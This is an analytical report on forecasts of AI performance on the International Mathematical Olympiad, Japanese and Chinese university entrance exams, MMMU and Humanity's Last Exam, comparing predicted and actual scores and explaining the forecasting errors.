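Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day and only pen and paper. Every solution has to be a proof, which human experts mark out of 7, so a perfect total is 42. They give partial credit sparingly. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025), a contestant who finds the right number without proving it gets at most one point. Each day usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem. The hard ones, problems 3 and 6, can be very difficult even for professional mathematicians.

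Medals depend on rank, and about 8% of contestants usually get gold, so the cutoff score changes every year. Full marks on four problems were enough for gold in three of the ten contests before 2025, while contestants needed five in the other seven.

A forecast about gold can therefore depend on one problem. Suppose an AI is certain to solve four problems and has a 30% chance of solving each of the other two. It is sure of gold if four are enough, and has a 1 − 0.7² = 51% chance if it needs five. If there is a 30% chance that four will be enough, its overall chance of gold is 66%. Replacing one of the four certain problems with another that it has a 30% chance of solving would lower its overall chance to 35%.

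The cutoff also depends on how hard the problems are for people, and different problems may be hard for an AI. An AI built for geometry would have its best chance in a year when hard geometry problems had lowered human scores.

### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known forecast came from a November 2021 debate between Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. They disagreed about how smoothly AI would progress and wanted something to bet on. The Metaculus crowd gave about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky doubled that chance to "at least 16%".

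Christiano, who had competed in the IMO, first thought an AI gold medal by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate after looking up past problems and medal cutoffs. The final terms are in his *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI built before the contest would win gold under human time limits in at least one contest from 2022 to 2025. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, and guessed 20% for a silver or bronze.

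He had almost no trend to extrapolate, so he reasoned from the problems. In a July 2025 note on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the market about the bet, he recalled that he had mainly been thinking of automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. He thought one might solve the two easy problems, geometry, and some standard types of equation and inequality, and that this would be enough for gold in 10% to 20% of years. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

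Even a 10% chance each year gives a 34% chance of at least one success over four independent contests. His 8% therefore implied that nobody was likely to have such a prover ready in time.

Christiano also set out how much he thought the result should count. An AI gold medal would be one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, because Yudkowsky would have given it twice the probability that Christiano had (log₂ 2 = 1). If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, since he would have given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, a ratio of 1.1. Christiano accepted that observers might reasonably update by less, because neither of them had studied the question for long.

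Some readers thought both numbers were too low. One commenter, a former IMO silver medalist who had served on the jury of a harder contest, argued that existing algebra software could already solve most geometry problems. If a paper had two of these problems, an AI would need to solve only an easy combinatorics problem and one other problem to reach 28 points. He added that specialized methods might have solved the five easiest problems of 2015, for 35 points, while still being far from able to solve the sixth. Another commenter put the chance of gold at 30%. On Manifold, one trader said he had bet the price down from 58% to 40% and considered it a bargain.

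### The tournament and the Metaculus date

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast the same milestone later in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of an AI gold by 2025 and experts gave 8.6%. By the time of the tournament, Minerva's score on MATH had far exceeded forecasts, though MATH requires only a final answer, not the proofs required at the IMO.

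Others were more optimistic by the following spring. In a discussion of a May 2023 bet, *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, one commenter guessed a 30% to 35% chance even for an AI that had never trained on old contest problems.

The Metaculus date also moved a long way. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) opened in March 2021, and by October 2024 it had 281 forecasters and a median of July 2026, with the middle half of the forecast running from March 2025 to October 2028. The median had hardly changed by 4 July 2025, less than two weeks before that year's contest, when Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) listed it as 21 June 2026. The same page shows a median of 10 January 2026 for gold by a publicly available language model.

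The first systems to reach gold did so later that month, but they were neither open-source nor publicly available, so they did not settle either question. These medians depended on both when such a system would exist and when developers would release it.

### Falling prices before the 2025 contest

A second Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, covered only the 2025 contest. It required human time limits but allowed either formal or ordinary written proofs. Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO* displayed both markets' prices that May and June.

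| Date | Gold at the 2025 contest | Christiano–Yudkowsky market |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2024 | 65% | |
| 31 January 2025 | 77% | |
| 25 May 2025 | 52% | 69% |
| 7 June 2025 | 45% | 58% |
| 12 July 2025 | | 45% |

The price on the bet had once been around 85% but was down to about 40% just before the result, according to a commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025).

Traders had some reason to lower their estimates. No AI model did well at first on that March's USAMO, the US national olympiad, which has the same format as the IMO. By July the best general-purpose models could solve only its two easiest problems, and Google had said that Deep Think, an unreleased version of Gemini, could solve a third problem. Many people expected a formal system, rather than a general-purpose model, to win the first AI gold, but Google had published little about its formal system since the previous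 summer.

The markets differed by 13 to 17 points, although both depended almost entirely on the same contest. The wording of the bet may explain some of the gap. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025", so he could have claimed a win from an attempt later in the year.

### From silver to a perfect score

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems for 28 points, one short of that year's gold cutoff. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handles geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language. *AI achieves silver-medal standard* reports that the geometry problem took 19 seconds but that others took up to three days, so even one more point would not have won the bet.

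A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6. Each scored 35 points, exactly the gold cutoff, which 72 of the 630 human contestants reached, according to Marcus (2025), *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*. Both companies used language models that wrote ordinary proofs within the two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. IMO graders marked Google's answers. OpenAI hired former medalists, three of whom had to agree on the mark for each proof, according to the company's statement in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*.

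The price on the bet rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market later resolved yes with confirmation from Christiano. The table lists scores for the main forecasts of gold by 2025. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

| Forecast | Probability of gold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, February 2022 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky, February 2022 | 16% | 0.71 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
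| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Manifold, 12 July 2025 | 45% | 0.30 |

Yudkowsky won the bet even though he had thought gold was unlikely. The superforecasters did worst, giving gold about a seventh of the probability he did. The Manifold price was much more accurate, but traders had three more years of evidence, including the silver-level score.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced perfect scores of 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42, according to the official scoreboard cited in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*. After the students had taken the exam, the companies received the problems and had to submit answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that its testing rules banned human intervention and that IMO organizers graded the solutions. Investor Deedy Das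 tried the problems on four other systems and reported 42 points for each, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

At least one published forecast for 2026 had been more cautious. Its low end was an AI solving that year's hardest problem, and *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) judges that systems had decisively achieved this.

### Why the forecasts were too low

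Many forecasters expected the first gold to come from a formal system. Christiano did in 2022, and in July 2025 Epoch AI still gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google published a result. It gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, which would earn a bronze or silver.

This assumption explains part of the forecasting error. The start-up Harmonic produced formal proofs of the same five problems in 2025, so forecasters were right that the formal approach could solve enough of them. But Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* says that formal systems still needed specially written questions and days of computing, so forecasters who doubted that a formal system would meet the time limit were also right. Their mistake was to give language models so little chance. If a formal system has a 40% chance and a language model has an independent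 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 43%, close to the market price. Raising the language model's chance to 30% increases the combined chance to 58%.

A new training method may be why language models reached a gold-medal score. Developers had mostly trained reasoning models on problems with short answers that a computer can check. OpenAI said it had found a way to train on tasks whose results are harder to verify, such as written proofs. It also said it had let the model work for hours, with many lines of reasoning in parallel.

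Even people at OpenAI doubted that a model would win gold. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei, who led the work, recalls that when he joined the company he thought gold was really unlikely in 2025. About two months before the contest, a colleague said he would accept two-to-one odds against it, which implies a chance below one-third. Wei had also been too pessimistic in 2021, when, as a student of Steinhardt's, he predicted a best score of 30% on MATH by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

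The ideas behind the method came together only about six months before the contest, so forecasters in 2022 could not have allowed for it specifically. They could have allowed for some unknown advance, but the superforecasters, at 2.3%, gave that possibility very little weight.

The new method may not have been necessary. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve. It uses a US team coach's difficulty ratings, in which easy problems are rated around 5 to 10 and the hardest 50. The 2025 problems were rated 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. In May, Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30, and in 2024 AlphaProof had solved one rated 40, though by a long, tedious analysis of cases. Google's public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also solved the 2025 problem rated 25 when it had several attempts and could compare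 its own answers.

On this view, the main achievement was reliability, because the experimental models wrote five complete proofs with one submission each. Ordinary models were much less reliable. According to *TheBayesian's Shortform* (TheBayesian, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31% from a single try, compared with 83% for the two gold-level systems. TheBayesian thought the problems were easy and was not surprised by a gold medal, but was surprised that a general language model had won it.

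The ratings also show how much luck was involved. Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below. Even a forecaster who knew that AI could solve every problem rated up to 25 and none harder would have had good reason to bet against gold, unless they expected four solved problems to be enough. On that basis, a price of 40% to 45% was a reasonable forecast. AI's true limit may have been higher than 25, though, because the contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50.

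This affected one of Epoch AI's own forecasts. Epoch AI gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6. Both companies' models solved problem 3, so the event happened, but that year's problem 3 was unusually easy and Epoch AI saw no creativity in the solutions.

The lack of a gradual score excuses the 2022 forecasts more than the 2025 ones. Early systems could improve a great deal without fully solving an olympiad problem, and the answer to a medal question stays "no" until a system reaches the cutoff. By July 2025, however, forecasters had the silver-level result, the difficulty of each problem AI had solved, and the USAMO scores. They may have given too much weight to the USAMO scores, most of which came from public models, while the companies had stronger unreleased ones.

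Christiano attributed his first, even lower estimate to people's tendency to overrate the difficulty of tasks in their own field. He did not think this accounted for most of the later error. In his note before the 2025 contest, he wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. If progress had been slightly slower or the problems harder, gold might have come in 2026, and all the forecasts from 2022 would have looked reasonable.

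### Disputes over what counted as a win

Google worked officially with the IMO in 2025, and the IMO certified its result, while OpenAI tested its model on its own, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI's score was exactly at the gold cutoff, so the model would have had a silver if an official grader had taken off a single point for an unclear step, and many readers found its proofs hard to follow. Christiano had said beforehand that he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible and would not quibble over 6 points or 7. The bet did not depend on OpenAI's score in any case, because Google's was certified.

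The companies also disagreed about when they were allowed to announce their results. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, quotes a claim that companies working with the IMO had agreed to wait until 28 July. OpenAI announced on 19 July. Its researcher Noam Brown said that an IMO board member had asked him only to wait until after the award ceremony, which OpenAI did. He also said the IMO had earlier invited OpenAI to a version of the contest in Lean, but never to one with ordinary written proofs. Google announced on 21 July, with the IMO's permission.

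The mathematician Terence Tao raised a broader objection about test conditions. He wrote that a team of students would do much better if they had several days, could work together, got hints from their leader, or submitted only the best of six answers. He added that a team that solved nothing could withdraw without anyone knowing it had tried. He declined to comment on results whose methods the company had not disclosed in advance. Google's model had received general hints on IMO problems and a collection of good solutions to other problems. Mowshowitz replied that nearly all high-school students would still score zero with most of these advantages, so the objections mattered mainly for comparing AI systems with each other.

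Time limits were another point of disagreement. Epoch AI did not consider AlphaProof's three days very relevant, because engineers can usually make a working system faster. Christiano considered them decisive, because his rules required a system to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours. The system could generate many candidate proofs but had to choose one itself, so a company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best.

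Traders on the bet had also argued for months about whether it would count if a new model solved the 2024 problems without having seen them in training. According to Manifold, Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest would count, because the AI had to exist before the problems did.

A market with about $1 million in trading used a different rule. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* gives the wording, under which the market would resolve "yes" if any AI won gold by the end of the year, as determined by the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize. Both require developers to share their system publicly. Metaculus forecasters had given the prize's main award only a 17% chance of being won in 2025, when Manifold traders put the chance of gold under the terms of the bet at about 45%. Despite two gold-level scores that summer, the last trades on the $1 million market priced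 "no" at 99.9 cents on the dollar.

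## University entrance exams and questions with diagrams

University entrance exams include circuit diagrams, maps and graphs, whereas olympiad mathematics problems are nearly all text. An AI taking an entrance exam therefore has to read the figures before it can reason about the questions that use them. One of the earliest AI exam score targets with a set date was for a university entrance exam.

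### The Todai Robot Project

In 2011 Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) set out to build a program that could get into the University of Tokyo, the country's top university. According to NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013), the program was to get a high score by 2016 on the National Center Test, a nationwide multiple-choice exam for university applicants, and to pass the University of Tokyo's own written exam in 2021.

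To solve a mathematics question, the program translated the text into logical expressions, turned those into a formula and passed the formula to a solver. For a physics question, it simulated the situation, such as a weight on a spring, and chose the option closest to the result.

The translation was the weak point. Yusuke Miyao, who helped direct the project, gave the example of a factory that builds 3 cars a day and has to build 12. He said a computer would find an integral far easier, because it had no concept of a car or a factory. He also said photos, graphs and comic strips were extremely difficult for computers.

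Takuya Matsuzaki, who worked on the mathematics, estimated in 2013 that the existing design could in principle solve about half of the Center Test questions. He thought the researchers could reach the pass mark by starting with easy questions and gradually adding harder ones. He had almost no scores to extrapolate from, because the yearly mock exams only began that year.

The table shows how the program did on mock Center Tests in 2015 and 2016, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *センター試験模試6科目で偏差値50以上* (2016).

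| Subject (maximum score) | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese (200) | 90 | 96 |
| Mathematics, two papers (200) | 152 | 129 |
| English, written and listening (250) | 96 | 109 |
| Physics (100) | 42 | 62 |
| Japanese history (100) | 55 | 52 |
| World history (100) | 76 | 77 |
| **Total (950)** | **511** | **525** |

Japanese schools compare candidates by a "deviation value", which is 50 for the average candidate and rises by 10 for each standard deviation above the average. The program's overall value fell from 57.8 to 57.1, which is about the 76th percentile if scores follow a normal distribution. This gave it at least an 80% chance of admission to at least one course at 535 of 756 universities, but not at the University of Tokyo.

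People also rewrote the physics questions in a form the program could process and corrected parts of its translation of the mathematics questions. Without those corrections, it would have scored 43 on each mathematics paper instead of 70 and 59, and its total would have been 482.

### The decision to stop

According to Business Standard's *Japanese robot flunks top university entry exam*, an applicant to the University of Tokyo needed at least 80% on the Center Test, or 760 points. The program was 235 points short. It had gained 14 points in a year, and at that pace it would have needed another 17 years to reach 760.

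In November 2016 the team abandoned the goal. Noriko Arai, who led the project, told The Japan Times (2016) that AI was bad at questions that required a broad grasp of meaning. Benesse, an education company, reported her stronger conclusion that a robot could not pass the exams of the most selective national universities, because AI of the present and near future could not understand meaning. In her view, it could only give statistical answers based on large amounts of data, which would be useless on unfamiliar questions.

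Progress had been very uneven, though. On a mock version of the University of Tokyo's written mathematics exam for science applicants, the program scored 80 out of 120 in 2016 with no human help. It solved four of the six problems completely, and its deviation value of 76.2 put it in roughly the top half percent of candidates. A year earlier, on a different company's mock exam, it had earned 2 points for its final answers, and full credit for its working would have raised its score to at most 20. On the written world history exam, it scored only 16 out of 60 in 2016, but the student average was 14.5.

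English scores improved soon afterwards. The program had scored 95 out of 200 on the written English paper in 2016, a deviation value of 50.5. Researchers at the telecoms company NTT kept working on English as part of the project, and their system scored 185 on the 2019 paper, a deviation value of 64.1, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*. The system used deep learning, including language models trained on huge amounts of text. A simple application of these methods, without the team's own techniques, would have scored 154.

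By 2019, a forecaster had a reason to doubt Arai's verdict, at least for text. The same researchers still listed graphs, charts and leaflets as hard to process automatically.

### Language models take the same exam

LifePrompt, a Tokyo start-up, now gives OpenAI's latest model the real entrance exams each year. It tested the models on the University of Tokyo exam in March 2024 and March 2025, according to its founder's slides (Endo, 2025, *AI時代の組織の形と身につけていくべき能力*). Students take the exam in late February, so the models could not have learned the questions in training.

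ChatGPT scored 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026 on Japan's Common Test, which replaced the Center Test in 2021, according to IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams*. These scores cover the subjects that applicants to one of the university's humanities tracks usually take. A logistic curve through the first two scores predicts 98% for 2026, 1 point too high. Assuming no change from 2025 would have given a forecast 6 points too low, and a straight line would have predicted an impossible 116%.

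The university's own exam was harder. Applicants can get up to 550 points, 110 from the Common Test and 440 from the written exam. GPT-4 failed in 2024, but the next year two models passed for Science III, the track that leads to medicine and has the highest pass mark. *AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開* (Matsuo, 2025) reports scores of 374 for OpenAI's o1 and 369 for R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

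Both models passed very narrowly. The lowest successful applicant to Science III had 368.67 points in 2025, according to the University of Tokyo's *令和７(2025)年度 一般選抜* (2025), so R1 passed by about a third of a point. Both models would have failed against the previous year's lowest mark of 380.48, although the two exams may not have been equally hard. Teachers from Kawaijuku, a large cram school, marked the written answers, and R1 would have failed if they had taken off one more point.

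Relying on the wrong source could have made a forecast about 2025 resolve incorrectly. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) quotes a LifePrompt official as saying that ChatGPT had not come within range of a pass "last year". The official also mentions a two-year improvement, so "last year" probably meant 2024 rather than 2025.

In 2026, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 for Science III, 50 points more than the best human applicant, and 452 in the humanities, where the best human applicant scored 434. LifePrompt gave it the questions as images, according to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*, and Kawaijuku's teachers again marked the written answers. The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exam After Failing Two Years Ago* reports that the model could not search the internet. In mathematics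 for science applicants, ChatGPT's score rose from 38 out of 120 in 2025 to full marks in 2026.

ChatGPT's weakest subject was world history, where it got 25%. The graders thought it had the knowledge but connected its points poorly, and it lost some marks for writing too much. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 80% in the same subject and a total of 496 for Science III. So a good forecast of ChatGPT's total could have been far too high if applied to world history, and would have been little help in predicting the best AI score in that subject.

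The published marks are given by subject, so they do not show how much lower the models scored on questions with figures. Academic Jobs' *AI Exam Breakthrough* mentions lower scores on such questions. The gap cannot have been large in the sciences, because ChatGPT got full marks in mathematics and over 90% in physics and chemistry.

### What the Todai case says about forecasting

The team originally aimed to pass by March 2022, but the first pass came in the early 2025 exam, three years late. This was a fairly small error for a ten-year target set with almost no data. Arai's later judgment is harder to score because she gave no date for "near future", and it was correct if she meant five years but not if she meant ten.

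The researchers were roughly right about when AI would pass, but they expected it to do so by translating questions into formulas. That method worked well for some mathematics problems and badly elsewhere. The models that passed had instead learned from enormous amounts of text, an approach that Arai had considered hopeless for unfamiliar questions. Forecasters of the olympiad gold medal made a similar mistake when they concentrated on formal proof systems. In both cases, people who knew the leading method well could see its limits but gave too little weight to a different one.

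The Asia Business Daily mentions experts who expect perfect scores in almost all subjects within two years, a new forecast that is still open. ChatGPT already had full marks in nine of 15 Common Test subjects in 2026, according to Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*, but perfect scores require extreme reliability. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get a perfect score on a 50-question paper only 22% of the time (0.97⁵⁰). Judging the forecast will also require a definition of "almost all" and a rule for essays, since two graders may disagree about what deserves full marks.

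### China's gaokao

The gaokao is the exam most Chinese students must take to enter university. In June 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested seven models on it, and teachers helped grade the papers. The models averaged 81% in English and 67% in Chinese but only 36% in mathematics, according to Asia News Network's *AI scores high in China's 'gaokao' language tests, low in math* (2024). Global Times' *AI models get poor score when tackling gaokao questions* reports that the best mathematics score was 75 out of 150.

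By July 2025 most large models could score above 130 in mathematics, according to Caixin Global (2025). A ByteDance product scored 144 on one version of the national paper and full marks on another. The typical model of 2025 was therefore at least 55 points ahead of the best model of 2024. The first reasoning models came out in between, so a forecaster relying on results from before September 2024 would probably have missed most of this gain. PulseAugur's *Tencent's Yuanbao LLM scores perfect on Gaokao, aids college applications* reports that Yuanbao also got full marks in 2026.

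Some mathematics scores exclude questions with diagrams. besthub.dev describes a test of several leading models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that removed the only question with a diagram "to avoid ambiguity". That question was worth 5 points and the remaining multiple-choice and fill-in questions were worth 68, so a model that cannot read diagrams could get 100% on the shortened set but only 93% on the full one. The testers also ran each question three times and averaged the results. o3 got 3.3 points for a 5-point question that it answered correctly twice, whereas a student, with only one attempt, would have got 5 or 0.

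Another reason essay scores are uncertain is that a test may use only one grader and one essay per model. When a Chinese newspaper gave six models the 2026 Shanghai essay question, each wrote one essay, and one former teacher marked them all on criteria that included having a human touch. DeepSeek V4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for first with 66 points, and GPT-5.5 came last with 53, according to unwire.hk (2026). We can't tell from this test how much of the 13-point gap would remain in a second one.

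### MMMU and MMMU-Pro

Entrance exams change every year, which protects them from contamination but makes trends harder to measure. MMMU, by contrast, is a fixed benchmark of college-level questions with images. Xiang Yue and colleagues released it in November 2023 with about 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks. The questions cover 30 subjects, and their images include charts, maps, sheet music and chemical structures.

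The researchers also tested 90 college seniors, three in each subject, who could use textbooks but not the internet. The seniors scored between 76.2% and 88.6%, so a forecast that AI will reach "human expert level" on MMMU could refer to any score in a 12-point range. OpenAI's models passed the bottom of that range in 2024 and were still below the top a year later.

| OpenAI model | Date of result | MMMU score |
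|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | November 2023 | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 69.1% |
| o1 | September 2024 | 78.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 82.9% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 84.2% |

Dated public forecasts for MMMU are hard to find, so the comparison here is with a trend line. A logistic curve through the first two scores, with no floor, predicts 89% for August 2025, about 5 points above GPT-5's score. The same kind of curve was 4 to 8 points too low for MMLU in 2023. Errors in the answer key may explain some of the shortfall on MMMU, and two early scores are a weak basis for any trend.

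High scores on MMMU also do not prove that a model reads images well, because it can answer some of the questions from the text alone. GPT-4 answered many medical questions this way when their pictures were missing. In September 2024 the researchers released a harder version, MMMU-Pro. They removed questions that text-only models could answer, increased the number of options from four to as many as ten, and added a format in which the question appears inside the image.

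Models scored about 17 to 27 points lower on MMMU-Pro, the harder version of MMMU, than on the original. GPT-4o, for example, scored 69.1% on MMMU and 51.9% on MMMU-Pro. By November 2025, 14 months after its release, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 81.0% on MMMU-Pro, which left less room for improvement. A forecaster who confused the two versions could have been off by more than a year of progress.

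### Reading errors and reasoning errors

A model can fail an image question because it misreads the figure or reasons badly about it. The MMMU paper examined 150 of GPT-4V's errors and attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to reasoning.

This matters for forecasts because reading figures and reasoning may improve at different speeds. Suppose a model reads 80% of the figures on an exam correctly and solves 60% of the problems whose figures it has read correctly. If it fails whenever it misreads a figure, it scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. If better reasoning raises the 60% to 95%, the score rises to 76%, and better reasoning alone can't raise it above 80%. A forecaster who expected image questions to catch up with text questions would have predicted 95%.

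Recent evidence suggests that reading images is now the bigger obstacle on simple tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs without steam in the front of a picture, and in another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

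The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single attempt. When they had to answer consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question, they averaged 85.8%. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks.

The 73% is not an estimate for academic exams, because the test was built around questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in an earlier trial, and because the share depends on how many questions have images. But the test separates the two kinds of error better than a college exam does. Its questions need almost no specialist knowledge or complex reasoning, so a wrong answer about a picture is more likely to come from misreading it.

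In a 2025 comparison from the University of Hong Kong's business school, *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, reasoning also did not produce the large gains on images that it produced in mathematics. GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 91 on the image-based part, and GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 90. Alibaba's Qwen 3 did worse with its thinking mode (78) than without it (81), while ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro did better with it (85 compared with 82). These 3-point differences between single models could be chance. On olympiad-level problems, GPT-5 with reasoning led by a wide margin.

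This would explain why the MMMU trend line was too high while many text forecasts were too low. It also suggests that image forecasts could suddenly become too low if a new way of processing pictures removed many errors at once.

Developers can avoid some reading errors by giving models tools. Researchers gave Physics Supernova, an AI agent they presented in 2025, a separate tool for analyzing images because physics problems sometimes require precise measurements from a graph. The agent scored 23.5 out of 30 on the theory problems of that year's International Physics Olympiad, which would have placed it 14th among 406 contestants.

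### Rules for questions with images

Testers who cannot or do not want to supply an image have several options, which lead to different scores. They can replace the image with a written description, but then the person who writes it interprets the image for the model. If the description says that two resistors in a circuit are in parallel, the model no longer has to work this out from the drawing. The Todai team's program got the same kind of help from physics questions translated by hand.

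Testers can also remove the image but keep the question, which usually lowers the score, or drop the question, which raises the score if the model is worse at images than at text. The size of the effect depends on how many questions have images. About 14% of Humanity's Last Exam requires them, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Humanity's last exam, the test that modern AI still struggles to pass*. At that share, a model that scores 50% on text questions and 30% on image questions gets 47% overall, 3 points less than on a text-only leaderboard. If half the questions had images, it would get 40%.

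A forecaster can allow for this by predicting the scores on text and image questions separately and weighting them by their marks. Suppose 60 of the 100 marks on next year's exam are for text questions and 40 for questions with figures. If she expects the best model to get 95% of the text marks and 75% of the figure marks, her forecast is 87. She might be fairly sure of the text score but think the image score could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Her total would range from 81 to 93, with nearly all of that uncertainty coming from how well the model will read the figures.

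## Humanity's Last Exam: forecasts that ran ahead of the scores

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, their benchmark of very hard academic questions, in January 2025. Forecasters overestimated how well AI models would score on it, at least when the models had to answer without tools, although they had underestimated AI in most of the earlier cases.

### Questions that current models failed

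Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions wrote the exam's questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best ones. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that every draft question had to pass before human review. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all tried to answer it, along with two more OpenAI models if it had no image. Every model had to fail a question that asked for a short written answer, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed.

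Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models. Expert reviewers narrowed these to about 6,000 candidates, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the organizers' later version of the paper in *Nature*. The organizers then chose a public set, initially 2,700 questions, and kept other questions private. In April 2025, they settled on 2,500 public questions after removing errors and questions that a web search could easily answer, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

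Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and no other subject area exceeds 11%. About 14% of the questions need an image. Most questions require a short exact answer, and the 24% that are multiple-choice have at least five options, so a model that only guessed would score below 5%.

### Why scores started low and rose fast

In the first results, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The organizers had already tested candidate questions on these four models and thrown out most of the ones they could answer. The scores were above zero mainly because a model can fail a question on one attempt and get it right on another.

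A newer model does not have this handicap. Suppose an old model can answer 400 of 1,000 draft questions (40%) and a new one can answer 550 (55%), including 360 of the same 400. If the organizers drop the 400 questions that the old model can answer, the old model scores 0% on the remaining 600 and the new model answers 190 of them, or 32%. The 15-point improvement now looks like 32 points. If a third model can answer 700 of the drafts, including 380 of the 400, it scores 53% on the filtered exam. This second 15-point improvement adds only about 22 points, so a forecaster who extends the first rise will overestimate the third model's score.

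Not all of the early progress came from this effect. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not used to filter the questions, scored 13.4% on the text questions, compared with 7.8% for o1. Its lead came mostly from mathematics (18.6% against 7.4%) and physics (15.3% against 6.9%), and it did worse than o1 in the humanities. If filtering had been the only cause, o3-mini should have been ahead in the humanities too.

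### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Phan and colleagues wrote that it was "plausible" that models would exceed 50% on the exam by the end of 2025, because models had quickly gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores on other benchmarks. "Plausible", like "quite possible" in the bar exam forecast, does not specify a probability, so the remark cannot be scored properly. The *Nature* version, published in January 2026, omits the remark.

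The Metaculus question about the best score before 2026 opened on 18 March 2025. Its median was 64.6% with 14 forecasters and 55.4% with 24. Both figures date from between the opening and the end of the year, and 55.4% is probably the later one because it includes more forecasters.

On Manifold, 55 traders put the expected score at 53.8%. This forecast dates from late March 2025 or later, because one trader had already noted the 18.8% score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was released that month.

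### Results with and without tools

Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scored 38.3% on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard. That was still the highest score there on 2 February 2026, according to Good Judgment Open. By the end of 2025, systems that could search the web and run code had reached about 50%. The table shows how far each forecast exceeded these two results.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Predicted score | Error without tools (38.3%) | Error with search and code (about 50%) |
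|---|---|---|---|
| Organizers, early 2025 | Over 50% "plausible" | At least 12 points | Close |
| Metaculus, 14 forecasters | 64.6% | 26 points | 15 points |
| Metaculus, 24 forecasters | 55.4% | 17 points | 5 points |
| Manifold, 55 traders | 53.8% | 16 points | 4 points |

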